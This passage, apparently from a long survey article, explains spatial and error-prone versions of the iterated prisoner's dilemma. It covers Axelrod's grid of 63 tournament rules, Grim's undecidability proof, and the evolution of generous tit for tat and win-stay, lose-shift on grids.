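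Without errors, tit for tat soon dominates the grid, as *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* (Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau, 2022) had found with the same layout. The 2024 study therefore gave every player a small probability of making the opposite of its intended move, and varied that probability. At the lowest error rates, waves cross the grid. Unconditional cooperators advance into areas of tit for tat, defectors replace the cooperators, and tit for tat expands into the defectors from behind. At other rates, thin filaments of defectors survive in a grid full of tit for tat, or defectors and tit for tat form a mottled pattern.

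The most striking pattern is a field of tit for tat dotted with clusters of unconditional cooperators, each ringed by defectors. It appears when 1 per cent of moves go wrong, and the scores explain it. At that rate two unconditional cooperators average 2.99 points a move against each other, since a mistake costs them one round and no more. Two tit for tat players average close to 2.25, because each mistake sets off retaliation. Over eight neighbours:

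- an unconditional cooperator in the middle of a cluster scores about 24 a move;
- a defector touching three of the cluster's members scores about 20;
- a tit for tat player surrounded by its own kind scores about 18.

The cooperators at the edge of the cluster score poorly, but each has a neighbour inside the cluster that outscores the defectors, so they keep cooperating. The defectors outscore both the edge cooperators and the tit for tat players outside, so the ring survives and stops the cooperators from spreading through the tit for tat field, as they otherwise would. The ring cannot grow far, because a defector that touches no unconditional cooperator scores only about 8.

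Retaliation does not help the players in the cluster. They survive only because they are clustered, as in Nowak and May's model, and the defectors around them survive by exploiting players who never retaliate. When Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau gave players random partners from across the grid instead of adjacent ones, the clusters did not form.

Champagne-Ruel and colleagues summarize these dynamics as a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Defectors quickly replace unconditional cooperators, groups of tit for tat players replace defectors more slowly, and unconditional cooperators very slowly replace tit for tat. Unconditional cooperators have an advantage in this last step because they don't retaliate after accidental defections, whereas in the error-free games described earlier they spread by drift.

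If the three rates are γ, β and α in that order, the population is in balance when unconditional cooperators, tit for tat players and defectors are in the ratio β : γ : α. Each strategy's share depends on how fast one of the other two replaces the other. With α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, which correspond to an error rate of about one move in 100,000, tit for tat has 59 per cent of the population, unconditional cooperators 29 per cent and defectors 12 per cent. Defectors are scarce because the unconditional cooperators they exploit replace tit for tat players so slowly. In a well-mixed population with these rates, the shares would circle around that balance indefinitely.

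Champagne-Ruel and colleagues also let players swap places with a neighbour. When swaps are rare, the ringed clusters persist at an error rate of 1 per cent. As swaps become more frequent, the patterns grow and start to move, until they are as large as the grid and tit for tat takes it over. If tit for tat players swap far more often than unconditional cooperators, tit for tat wins at much lower rates of swapping. If unconditional cooperators are the more mobile players, defectors tend to do better.

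## The tournament's strategies placed on a grid

Most of the grid studies described so far gave players two or three strategies, but in the eighth chapter of his book Axelrod had put all 63 rules from his second tournament on a single grid. He also proved that a strategy that can keep out any single newcomer in a well-mixed population can do so on a grid too.

### A proof about one newcomer

In Axelrod's territorial system, each player plays its four neighbours, and its score is the average over those four games. The player then imitates the highest scorer, choosing at random if several neighbours tie.

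Axelrod says that a newcomer's strategy territorially invades if every cell eventually converts to it. A strategy is territorially stable if no single newcomer can territorially invade it. In Proposition 8, he states that every collectively stable strategy is also territorially stable.

In the proof, the newcomer's four neighbours are all natives, so its average score is what its strategy earns against a native. Because the native strategy is collectively stable, that is no more than natives earn from each other. Each neighbour may score badly, since one of its games is against the newcomer, but the native on its far side plays only natives and earns the full native score. The neighbour therefore always has a native to copy who does at least as well as the newcomer.

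At w = 0.9 with the usual payoffs, a lone defector among tit for tat players averages 14 points, its neighbours average 24.75, and the players beyond them average 30. The neighbours keep tit for tat, and the defector switches to it. At w = 0.6 the defector averages 6.5 and its neighbours 6, so it keeps defecting. It cannot spread, because the tit for tat players further out average 7.5, which is more than the defector does.

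Collective stability allows a newcomer to score as well as the natives, a case Axelrod's proof doesn't address. At w = 2/3, a player who alternates between defection and cooperation scores 9 against tit for tat, the same as the natives score against each other. Its neighbours score 8.25, so they choose at random between copying it and copying a native. The alternators can multiply briefly, but they do badly against each other and never hold more than five cells, so the proposition still holds. With a lone unconditional cooperator, everyone on the grid has the same score, so nobody converts, and the drift that undermines tit for tat in a well-mixed population cannot start.

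The result extends to other layouts, as long as each of the newcomer's neighbours has a neighbour that the newcomer does not touch. It also depends on the copying rule. In the line model of Nakamaru and colleagues, defectors could spread at values of w that would stop them in a well-mixed population, because a random neighbour filled each vacant site and players could not choose to copy the unharmed natives.

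The restriction to a single newcomer matters. Suppose tit for tat players and defectors alternate like the squares of a chessboard, with w at 0.9. Each player meets only the other strategy, so tit for tat players average 9 and defectors average 14. Every tit for tat player then copies a defector, so cooperation disappears in one generation. In a well-mixed population split evenly between the same two strategies, tit for tat would average 19.5 against the defectors' 12 and take over.

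### One defector when the future counts for little

If w is too low, no nice rule is safe even on a grid. Axelrod illustrates this with a single defector in a field of tit for tat players, with w = 1/3 and payoffs T = 56, R = 29, P = 6 and S = 0. Two tit for tat players get 43.5 points each from a game. A defector gets 59 against tit for tat, which gets 3, and two defectors get 9 each. In a well-mixed population, defectors would always do better and tit for tat would die out.

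On the grid, a player's average depends on how many of its four neighbours use tit for tat.

| Tit for tat neighbours | Tit for tat player's average | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.5 | 59 |
| 3 | 33.4 | 46.5 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 34 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 9 |

A note in Axelrod's book ranks these scores in a slightly different order, which his payoffs do not produce.

At the start, the defector averages 59. Its four neighbours average 33.4, and the players beyond them 43.5. All four neighbours copy the defector, so the first generation has five defectors in the shape of a plus sign.

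The defector in the middle now has no one to exploit and averages 9. The four defectors on the arms each still touch three tit for tat players and average 46.5. Eight tit for tat players touch an arm. They also have tit for tat neighbors who average 43.5, but the arms score more, so all eight switch to defection. The second generation has 13 defectors, arranged in a diamond.

The diamond grows to 25 defectors in the third generation. After that its sides grow more slowly than its tips. A defector at one of the four tips still touches three tit for tat players and scores 46.5, but a defector in the middle of a side touches only two and scores 34. The tit for tat player facing it can copy a tit for tat neighbor that scores 43.5, so it does not become a defector. The fourth generation therefore has 37 defectors instead of the 41 that would make a full diamond, with one cell missing from the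 middle of each side.

Whether defectors or tit for tat players advance depends on the shape of the border between them. Defectors spread from projecting points, and neither strategy gains along a diagonal side. Tit for tat advances along a straight row, because its players there score 33.4 and the defectors facing them score 21.5. By the nineteenth generation, Axelrod's picture shows long, winding borders and islands of cooperators that the defectors have bypassed. Tit for tat is losing, but less completely than it would if every player met every other.

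### Sixty-three rules on 252 cells

For his larger experiment, Axelrod gave each of the 63 rules four cells, which exactly filled a grid 14 cells high and 18 wide with wrapped edges. He reused the tournament's scores for each pair of rules instead of replaying the games. He placed the rules at random, let the players copy each other until nobody changed any more, and repeated this for a total of ten random placements.

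Each run stopped after 11 to 24 generations, by which time every rule that was not nice had disappeared. The remaining players cooperated with all their neighbours and scored 453 points each, so none had a more successful neighbour to copy. The rules that were not nice disappeared much faster than in the well-mixed simulation, where one of them, Paul Harrington's, was still growing after a hundred generations.

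The surviving rules mostly formed patches. Eleven rules remain in the final grid that Axelrod prints. The rule that came sixth in the tournament occupies more than a third of the cells, and Rudy Nydegger's occupies about a quarter. Tit for tat has 11 cells, and James Friedman's entry, 52nd in the tournament, has two.

Tit for tat started each of the ten runs with four cells and ended with an average of 17. If the 39 nice entries had shared the grid equally, each would have had between six and seven. Five other rules did better than tit for tat, and the most successful was Nydegger's, which averaged 40 cells after coming only 31st in the round robin.

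### Why a middling rule came out ahead

Nydegger's rule is nice and chooses its moves from a table based on the last three outcomes. Axelrod found it hard to analyse directly, so he looked at its scores. Its responses to defection led five of the 24 rules that are not nice to "apologise" by cooperating so much afterwards that Nydegger's rule scored more than the 453 points of steady mutual cooperation. No other nice rule did this against more than two opponents.

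In the round robin this helped little, because Nydegger's rule did badly against many of the others. Its results against two programs described earlier show this. The five that apologised included TRANQUILIZER, which starts defecting once it has built up some trust, but not TESTER, which defects at once to see what the other player will tolerate.

Suppose a player has TRANQUILIZER or TESTER on one side and nice rules on the other three, the nice neighbours lose no points in their other games, and the TRANQUILIZER or TESTER cell scores below 453. The player then averages three games at 453 points and one at the score in the table.

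| | Score against TRANQUILIZER | Average beside TRANQUILIZER | Score against TESTER | Average beside TESTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nydegger's rule | 456 | 453.75 | 305 | 415.9 |
| Tit for tat | 446 | 451.25 | 452 | 452.75 |

Tit for tat averages 452 points over the two positions, and Nydegger's rule about 435. But a player whose neighbours are all nice scores 453. Tit for tat falls just short of that in both positions, so both tit for tat players switch to a neighbour's rule. Nydegger's rule also loses its cell beside TESTER, but beside TRANQUILIZER its 453.75 is the highest score nearby, so all four neighbours copy it. After one generation, tit for tat has gone from two cells to none and Nydegger's rule from two to five.

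A player with a bad score loses only its own cell, however bad the score is, while the player with the best score in the area can take over four more. Copying the best neighbour therefore favours a strategy that sometimes scores highest over one that always scores close to the highest. Under the proportional rule of the well-mixed model, a lead of 0.75 points in 453 would increase a strategy's share by less than 0.2 per cent.

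The margins were modest, although Axelrod speaks of "outstanding success". In his full table of scores, Nydegger's rule earned fewer than 500 points in each of the five favourable games, so one such neighbour raised its average by less than 12 points. Some rules that were not nice gained much more by exploiting weak opponents, but, as in the well-mixed simulation, those gains ended when the weak opponents were gone. By contrast, players who copied Nydegger's rule continued to cooperate with it.

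Tit for tat still quadrupled its numbers because the situation in the example is rare at the start. Since 24 of the 63 rules are not nice, about 85 per cent of players begin with at least one neighbour that is not nice. Many nice rules lose heavily to such neighbours, so a rule that scores close to 453 against nearly everyone often has the best score in its neighbourhood. Nydegger's advantage matters more later, when only a few troublesome rules remain among nice ones.

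The ten runs show that the ranking from a round robin is a poor guide to which nice rule will spread on a grid. But ten runs with one set of scores are not enough to show that Nydegger's rule is good in general.

### Changing how players learn and die

Schimit, Santos and Soares (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in Axelrod tournament using cellular automata*, also gave the tournament's strategies to players who meet only their neighbours, but in their model players lose life points according to the moves made. When a player dies, a new one takes its place and copies the most successful strategy, which the researchers define using several measures of fitness. Tit for tat was not successful in this model.

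*The evolution of cooperation with different fitness functions using probabilistic cellular automata* (2015) explains the life points further, using the prisoner's dilemma and the related hawk-dove game instead of the tournament entries. A player faces each neighbour separately, and the payoff from each game is subtracted from its remaining life. Players on Axelrod's grid never die, but they may change strategy in every generation, and a bad score matters only if a neighbour has a better one. Tit for tat won the tournament but is not the best strategy on a grid in either model, and it does well in only one of them.

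Kirchkamp (1995), in *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept Axelrod's basic idea but objected to two simplifications. On Axelrod's grid, all players reconsider their strategies at the same time and then restart every game as if they had never met. In Kirchkamp's main model, a player reconsiders after a random interval of 20 to 28 periods, and any two neighbours have an even chance of playing in each period. A player that changes strategy starts afresh, but its neighbours still remember how it behaved before.

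Memory can keep two neighbours in conflict even after they have adopted the same nice strategy. In Kirchkamp's example, one player uses Friedman's unforgiving strategy from the first tournament, and the neighbour alternates between cooperation and defection. The first player soon starts defecting for good. If the neighbour then adopts Friedman's strategy, it opens with cooperation, meets a defection, and defects forever too. On Axelrod's grid, the two would have started again and cooperated.

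Tit for tat can have a similar problem when a player switches to it from always defect. The player opens with cooperation while a tit for tat neighbour is still answering the player's last defection, and the two then take turns defecting.

To keep the number of strategies manageable, Kirchkamp allowed only those that a machine with at most two states can carry out. There are 26, including tit for tat, Friedman's strategy, always cooperate and always defect. A player uses the same strategy against all its neighbours but tracks each one separately, so it can cooperate with one and retaliate against another. Most of the roughly 60,000 simulations used an 80-by-80 grid, and Kirchkamp varied the payoffs widely.

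When players could only always cooperate or always defect, cooperation survived in a small range of games where cooperating sacrificed little payoff, but it survived in many more games when all 26 strategies were available. With T set at 1 and P at 0, almost everyone cooperated when R was above two-thirds, in runs where every pair of neighbours played in every period. Axelrod's payoffs fall outside that range because his R is one half on this scale.

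Kirchkamp had thought that more complex strategies might lead players to defect sooner, but found that they made cooperation more common. One reason is that a player who can treat neighbours differently can retaliate against defectors without giving up cooperation with everyone else.

Kirchkamp also varied the distance over which players could see and copy others, from the eight nearest players to the whole of a smaller, 21-by-21 grid. As this distance grew, the range of games in which cooperation survived shrank gradually, and it was much smaller when players could copy anyone. Letting them play opponents further away had a similar effect. Cooperation on the grid therefore depended on both local play and local copying, which Axelrod had introduced together.

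In some of these populations, strategies with different payoffs continued to coexist, with one partly exploiting the other. On Axelrod's grid, all the players ended with equal scores.

Kirchkamp attributes the success of middling rules on Axelrod's grid to clustering, since a rule that does well against itself benefits when its copies are neighbours. Clustering cannot fully explain Nydegger's success, because all the nice rules earn the same 453 points against themselves. It helps to explain why nice rules beat the others, but Nydegger's rule spread further than other nice rules because of its apologies.

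### No general way to predict the winner

Grim (1997), in *The Undecidability of the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran two simulations that show how much the outcome can depend on where the players start. The grid had 64 by 64 cells, and each player copied the highest-scoring of its eight neighbours if that neighbour had scored more than it had. The players used the eight strategies defined by a fixed first move, a fixed reply to cooperation and a fixed reply to defection. Games were infinitely long, so a score was the average payoff per move, and the payoffs from the opening moves did not affect it.

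In the first simulation, the early leaders were always defect and a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects. Clusters of tit for tat survived among them, expanded, and occupied the whole grid by generation 22. Grim describes this as the usual result. The other simulation began with the same proportions of the eight strategies in a different random arrangement. By the fifth generation, the same two defecting strategies occupied almost the whole grid, and nothing changed after that.

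A few isolated tit for tat cells remained in that second grid. Each scored 1 point a move with each of its eight neighbours, 8 in all. The defectors around it also scored 8, so no cell switched strategy. Two adjacent tit for tat cells would have scored 10 each and started to spread.

Anyone can find out what happens on such a grid by running the simulation, but Grim proved that no method can always predict the outcome in advance. The proof concerns an infinite grid with a fixed background pattern, in which any finite arrangement of strategies can be placed. No procedure can correctly determine, for every such arrangement, whether a single strategy will take over more and more of the grid without limit.

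In the proof, Grim builds a computer out of players. He starts from *Wireworld*, Brian Silverman's cellular automaton in which signals travel along wires that can form logic gates. Silverman chose his cells' rules for this purpose, but Grim had to get the same behaviour from players who only compare scores and copy their highest-scoring neighbour.

Four strategies suffice for the wires and signals. One forms the background, one forms the wire, and two more make up the head and tail of a signal. A straight wire keeps its shape because of the scores:

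- a wire cell, with two wire neighbours and six background neighbours, scores 19.7;
- a background cell beside the wire scores only 15.9;
- a background cell one step further out, which touches no wire, scores 21.3.

The wire cells outscore every cell they touch, so they do not change. The background cells beside them would copy the wire, but the background cells further out score higher, so they copy those instead. The same effect protects natives from a lone newcomer in Axelrod's Proposition 8. With other carefully chosen scores, a signal moves along the wire one cell per generation.

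Grim then had to show that strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma could produce these scores. Each strategy opens with its own sequence of three moves, which identifies it to the opponent. It then repeats a fixed pattern of moves chosen for that opponent. A wire player and a background player, for instance, repeat a cycle of 106 moves. In each cycle the wire player gets 262 points and the background player 92, or about 2.47 and 0.87 a move.

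Two further strategies make what Grim calls a strategy bomb. Nine cells of an aggressive strategy sit inside a ring of a protective one, which contains them unless a signal arrives along a wire and breaks the ring. The aggressive strategy then spreads in all directions for ever.

These parts are enough to build any computer, with an endless loop of wire as its memory. Suppose some procedure could always tell whether an arrangement will end in conquest. A computer on the grid could run that procedure on its own arrangement, with its output wired to a bomb that goes off only if the answer is "no conquest". If the answer is "conquest", the bomb stays shut and there is no conquest. If the answer is "no conquest", the bomb goes off and conquest follows. The procedure is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

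Grim adapted this proof from Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. The proof also shows why prediction would be so hard. One could build a computer on the grid that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and sets off the bomb if it finds one. Predicting whether the aggressive strategy will spread would then mean settling Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

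The result applies to strategies that Grim designed for the proof, not to the 63 tournament entries or to tit for tat and always defect on their own. It also holds only on an infinite grid. On a finite grid without random tie-breaking, a computer can run the simulation until an arrangement repeats, though that may take far too long to be practical. Many cases on an infinite grid are also easy. Proposition 8 settles every case in which a single newcomer enters a population that uses a collectively stable strategy.

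## Errors, forgiveness and longer memory on a grid

The players on Axelrod's grid, like those in Grim's proof, never made a move by mistake. Tit for tat suffers more from mistakes than most strategies because it retaliates against every defection, even an accidental one. Adding errors to the grid therefore tests how forgiving a retaliatory strategy should be when players meet only their neighbours.

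### Two tit for tat players and one mistake

Suppose two tit for tat players have been cooperating when one defects by accident. In the next round each copies the other's last move, so the victim defects and the first player cooperates. They keep taking turns exploiting each other, the kind of echo Axelrod found in his first tournament, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Only another mistake can end the alternation. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both cooperate again. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects, both defect and get 1 point each until a further mistake starts the alternation again. When accidental defection and accidental cooperation are equally likely, the players in an endless game both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, alternate in half and both defect in a quarter. Each player then averages 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 ×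 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

The error rate does not appear in this sum because rarer mistakes make each phase last longer without changing the share of time spent in each. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that any noise, however slight, makes tit for tat do much worse, and that some unconditional generosity remedies this without inviting exploitation.

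The average score depends on which kind of mistake is more common. A formula in Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives an average of 1.89 points when accidental defections are twice as common as accidental cooperation, and 2.56 when accidental cooperation is twice as common.

These averages describe infinitely long games. If two players each make a mistake on 1 per cent of moves, about 82 per cent of ten-round games have no mistakes, so tit for tat loses little. Noise seriously hurts it only when the players meet often enough for mistakes to be likely.

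*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) used a tournament with noise to look for strategies that could cope better. Tit for tat did rather poorly, but strategies did well if they cooperated more than their partners.

### From tit for tat to generous tit for tat

In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund published a simulation that became the standard account of how forgiveness evolves. Each strategy consisted of two probabilities of cooperating, p if the other player had just cooperated and q if it had just defected. Always defect is (0, 0), always cooperate is (1, 1) and tit for tat is (1, 0). To represent errors, they allowed no probability of exactly 0 or 1, so tit for tat appeared as (0.99, 0.01).

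Games were infinitely long, so the opening moves did not count. If a player with strategy (p, q) meets one with strategy (p′, q′), its long-run rate of cooperation is

c = [q + (p − q)q′] ÷ [1 − (p − q)(p′ − q′)].

Swapping the two strategies gives the other player's cooperation rate, c′. With Axelrod's payoffs, the first player averages 1 + 4c′ − c − cc′ points a round.

Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 strategies at random and added (0.99, 0.01), a near copy of tit for tat, by hand. All 100 started with equal shares of a well-mixed population and grew or shrank by Axelrod's proportional rule. At first the strategies closest to always defect spread at the expense of those that cooperated too readily. Once the overly cooperative strategies had become rare, the defectors had little left to exploit, and the near copy of tit for tat, by then very scarce, recovered and replaced them. More forgiving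 strategies then replaced it, and the population ended with the strategy closest to (1, 1/3), known as generous tit for tat.

Without the strategy added by hand, most runs ended with the strategy closest to always defect. Nowak and Sigmund called tit for tat "the pivot, rather than the aim" of the evolution towards cooperation.

In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's dilemma*, Grim (1996) repeated the simulation with 121 strategies, spacing p and q at intervals of 0.1 and replacing 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99. The near copy of tit for tat had eliminated the defectors by generation 250. Then (0.99, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.99, 0.3) took over in turn, each becoming dominant before the next began to rise. Evolution stopped at (0.99, 0.3).

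The order is due in large part to the early losses. While the defectors were spreading, (0.99, 0.1) fell to a hundredth of its starting share, (0.99, 0.2) to less than a millionth and (0.99, 0.3) to less than a trillionth. Among near copies of tit for tat, which average 2.25 points with each other, (0.99, 0.3) would earn 2.92 and (0.99, 0.1) only 2.81. The most generous strategy, (0.99, 0.3), was therefore growing fastest, but it came last because its share had fallen so far.

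The payoff formula shows the gains and risks of forgiveness. In this table, p is 0.99 throughout, and always defect cooperates by accident 1 per cent of the time.

| Chance of forgiving, q | Average against its own kind | What always defect earns from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (nearly tit for tat) | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.90 | 1.42 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| 2/3 | 2.99 | 3.66 |

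Forgiving one defection in ten repairs most of the damage from errors. Forgiving more often adds little to what the players earn from each other but lets a defector take much more from them.

### Where the one third comes from

Suppose a player's partner always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. The two are cooperating, and the player considers defecting once. That brings T instead of R, a gain of 2 points. In the next round the player cooperates again, and the partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the player R − S, or 3 points. The defection breaks even when

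T − R = (1 − q)(R − S), or 2 = 3(1 − q), so q = 1/3.

The same calculation applies to forgiveness. If the partner has just defected by accident, it will cooperate in the next round, because it saw the player cooperate. The player then scores 5 points by retaliating or 3 by overlooking the accident, but retaliating risks retaliation in return, with an expected loss of 3(1 − q). Where partners forgive less than a third of the time, overlooking the accident scores more, and more generous strategies spread. Where they forgive more often, retaliation scores more, and so does unprovoked defection. Generosity therefore moves towards one third from either side.

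Always defect sets a separate limit. Against a partner that forgives with probability q, it earns 5 points with probability q and 1 point otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. That exceeds the 3 points of steady cooperation once q is above 1/2. For other payoffs, the lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* give the best level of forgiveness as the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

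With Axelrod's payoffs these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the temptation to defect now and then sets the limit.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved part of the simulated result for a population with only three strategies: a near copy of tit for tat, always defect, and one that always rewards cooperation and forgives defection with probability q. If q is not too high, the forgiving strategy eliminates the other two from some starting mixtures. With payoffs like Axelrod's and a somewhat higher q, the defectors can still die out, but the forgiving strategy then shares the population with the near copy of tit for tat. They conjecture that all three strategies can coexist at the highest values of q.

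The end point also depends on which strategies are available. According to the lecture notes, if the available strategy closest to generous tit for tat is too forgiving, always defect can return, tit for tat can defeat it again, and the cycle repeats. The notes' simulations with other payoffs sometimes ended with several strategies coexisting or with tit for tat failing to hold back the defectors.

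Grim notes that none of this contradicts Axelrod's tournament results. In a population of tit for tat players who never make mistakes, there is nothing to forgive, so a more generous strategy would score the same as tit for tat.

### Forgiveness among neighbours

Grim next put the 121 strategies on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, keeping the infinitely long games and the payoff formula. Players met only their neighbours and imitated the best. Each strategy started with about 83 cells, scattered at random.

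The results varied widely with the starting arrangement, because many strategies disappeared within a few generations. When a forgiving strategy won, it was usually (0.99, 0.1). If (0.99, 0.2) survived the early losses, it could eventually replace (0.99, 0.1), but (0.99, 0.3) always seemed to die out too soon. Under proportional growth, a strategy can shrink to a trillionth of its share and recover, but on a grid of 10,000 cells it disappears for good once its last cell switches to another strategy. Grim estimates that (0.99, 0.3) would have needed a population in the hundreds of trillions to survive its low point in the well-mixed run.

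In the well-mixed population, the near copy of tit for tat had to defeat the defectors before any more generous strategy could grow. The grid removed the need for this pivot, because (0.99, 0.1) beat the defectors directly.

To reduce the effect of early extinction, Grim started a new series with only eight strategies, drawn at random from the 121. Whenever one died out, another strategy drawn at random from the pool took over an eighth of the cells, scattered across the grid. This was meant to imitate a much larger grid, where every strategy would survive somewhere and could spread from there.

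These runs almost always ended with a strategy that returned cooperation 99 per cent of the time and forgave between 40 and 60 per cent of defections. In a typical final grid, (0.99, 0.5) held 3,696 of the 4,096 cells shown, and other strategies held the rest. The outcome was the same when the runs started with 16 strategies instead of eight, when each newcomer received 1 per cent of the cells instead of an eighth, or when the error rate was cut to one in a million.

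In this procedure, new strategies arrived only when an old one died out, so a few remnants that neither grew nor vanished could end the competition. Grim therefore ran a third series in which he added a six-cell block of a random strategy to the grid in every generation. Generous strategies dominated even more clearly, with either (0.99, 0.5) or (0.99, 0.6) occupying most of the grid.

### Why small groups of forgiving players spread

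On the grid, generous tit for tat still scores highest against copies of itself among the reactive strategies that no single newcomer can invade. That fits Axelrod's Proposition 8, since it forgives 1/3 of defections, the most a strategy can forgive without making some other strategy a better reply to it. But newcomers on a grid can arrive or form in groups, and Grim found that four cells of a strategy that forgives half of all defections can take over a grid of generous tit for tat.

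Suppose each player has a very small chance ε of defecting by accident after the other has cooperated. Two players who forgive with probability q then average about 3 − ε/q points a round with each other. That is 3 − 3ε for generous tit for tat, where q = 1/3, and 3 − 2ε for the newcomers, where q = 1/2. Against generous tit for tat, any strategy that returns cooperation just as reliably averages 3 − 3ε, however often it forgives. So a lone newcomer does as well as the generous tit for tat players around it, and a group of newcomers scores higher in the games its members play with each other.

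The natives next to the group also gain from its forgiveness, and each loses only 1.75ε a round in a game with a newcomer. Suppose every player has eight neighbours and the newcomers form a two-by-two block. Each newcomer plays three games inside the block and five against natives, and loses 3 × 2ε + 5 × 3ε = 21ε a round. A native beside the block plays at most two games with newcomers and loses at least 2 × 1.75ε + 6 × 3ε = 21.5ε. The newcomers lose less, so every native that touches the block copies them. The larger block has a bigger lead and keeps growing.

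Grim ran this test with ε at one in ten million, which gives the members of the first block a lead of only one twenty-millionth of a point. Under proportional growth, such a lead would take millions of generations to have much effect, so the conquest depends on the imitate-the-best rule as well as on forgiveness.

Always cooperate and generous tit for tat are even more closely matched. Players on either side of a straight border between them lose 14ε each, so small differences in the border's shape decide which strategy advances. When Grim placed a square of 16 unconditional cooperators in a field of generous tit for tat, they grew into a symmetrical pattern much like the ones Nowak and May found with defectors.

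Too much forgiveness still fails. In a well-mixed population, always defect outscores natives who forgive more than half of defections. On a grid it can outscore them without spreading for long, because players at the edge of a group of defectors can copy natives further back. Suppose the natives forgive 60 per cent of defections, each player has eight neighbours, and there are almost no errors. A lone defector scores 8 × 3.4 = 27.2 against the natives' 24, and all its neighbours copy it. The defectors at the corners of the new nine-cell block score only 20, less than the 21.4 of the natives diagonally outside them, and switch back. The block shrinks to a cross of five cells and then to one, and the cycle repeats. The block would keep growing only if the natives forgave more than 80 per cent of defections. Grim saw periodic growth of this kind when a single near defector entered a field of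 (0.9, 0.6).

Other invaders are more dangerous than always defect. One cell of (0.5, 0.6) conquered a field of near-unconditional cooperators, and one cell of (0.01, 0.8), which cooperates mostly after the other player defects, conquered a field of (0.99, 0.9). In Grim's surveys, small groups of some other strategy could always gain ground against any given strategy, so he distinguished invaders that grow for a while, those that keep growing, and those that eventually occupy any area you choose. Among the strategies that no small group can conquer, he then looked for the one that scores highest against its own kind. It forgave about two thirds of defections, twice as many as generous tit for tat, and he called it "bending over backwards". The strategies that won his runs fit this estimate, because 0.6 was the highest value in the pool below two thirds.

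Grim found the figure of two thirds by experiment. He tested blocks of two, four, six, nine and 16 cells and crosses of four, and checked whether each had reached a chosen distance within a chosen number of generations. A group of another shape, or a slower invader, might do better. He also called the outcomes of his runs typical without counting them. When he let only a random quarter or half of the cells update in each generation, the intricate patterns broke down, but generous strategies still did better than they would in a well-mixed population. He left updating one cell at a time for later work, and used the imitate-the-best rule throughout.

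### Remembering one's own last move

Tit for tat and its generous variants respond only to the other player's last move. They therefore cannot tell an unprovoked defection from a reply to their own mistake, and the generous variants have to forgive at random. A player that also remembers its own last move can tell the two apart, so it does not need to forgive at random.

Such a player can distinguish four outcomes of the last round, which correspond to the payoffs R, S, T and P. A strategy without random choices is a list of four replies in that order, with C for cooperate and D for defect. Tit for tat is CDCD. Win-stay, lose-shift is CDDC, because it keeps its move after a good payoff (R or T) and changes it after a bad one (S or P).

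| Strategy | After mutual cooperation (R) | After being exploited (S) | After exploiting the other (T) | After mutual defection (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | D |
| Friedman's unforgiving strategy | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

When one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by accident, it gets 5 points and defects again. Its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. The accident loses the pair 5 points in total. Two generous tit for tat players lose only 3 on average, but win-stay, lose-shift recovers without fail.

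The main advantage of win-stay, lose-shift is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. If a player using it defects against one by accident, it gets 5 points and so keeps defecting until another mistake interrupts it. Over a long game with rare errors, it averages about 4 points per round and the cooperator 1.5. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot drift into the population and open the way for defectors, as they can when everyone uses tit for tat.

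Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against always defect. It alternates between cooperating for 0 points and defecting for 1, so it averages half a point while the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Under Axelrod's payoffs that equals the reward for mutual cooperation, and since errors pull two win-stay, lose-shift players slightly below 3, a defector can invade. The strategy can prevent this by cooperating after mutual defection with some probability below 1, which brings the defector's average below 3.

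In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund simulated strategies of this type with mutation and errors. To their surprise, win-stay, lose-shift, which they called Pavlov, succeeded. As with generous tit for tat, the population was well mixed.

Win-stay, lose-shift's weakness against defectors should matter less on a grid. Suppose each player plays long games with its eight neighbours under Axelrod's payoffs, and a straight border separates win-stay, lose-shift from always defect. A player on the cooperative side scores 5 × 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 16.5, and a defector across the border scores 3 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 14, so cooperation advances. A lone defector can still convert its eight neighbours, but the resulting block stops growing because its corners score 18, while the win-stay, lose-shift players behind the border score almost 24.

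Win-stay, lose-shift has a harder time getting started among defectors. Four such players in a square would score 11.5 each, less than the 12 scored by the defectors beside them, so they would switch to defecting. A square of nine can grow. Tit for tat needs only two adjacent cells, so even on a grid it is much better at establishing cooperation among defectors.

In 1999, Brauchli, Killingback and Doebeli simulated competition on a grid among strategies that could cooperate with any probability after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Cooperation was more common than in a randomly mixed population, and the strategies changed less erratically over time. Win-stay, lose-shift and more generous versions of it did very well. The researchers argued that the ability of win-stay, lose-shift to correct errors matters more on a grid than its weakness against defectors, because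 successful strategies form clusters.

### When a player makes one move for all its neighbours

In the models described so far, each player plays a separate game with each neighbour and can forgive one while punishing another. The physicist Hugo Fort and co-workers dropped this assumption in two cellular automata, where win-stay, lose-shift was much less effective at restoring cooperation.

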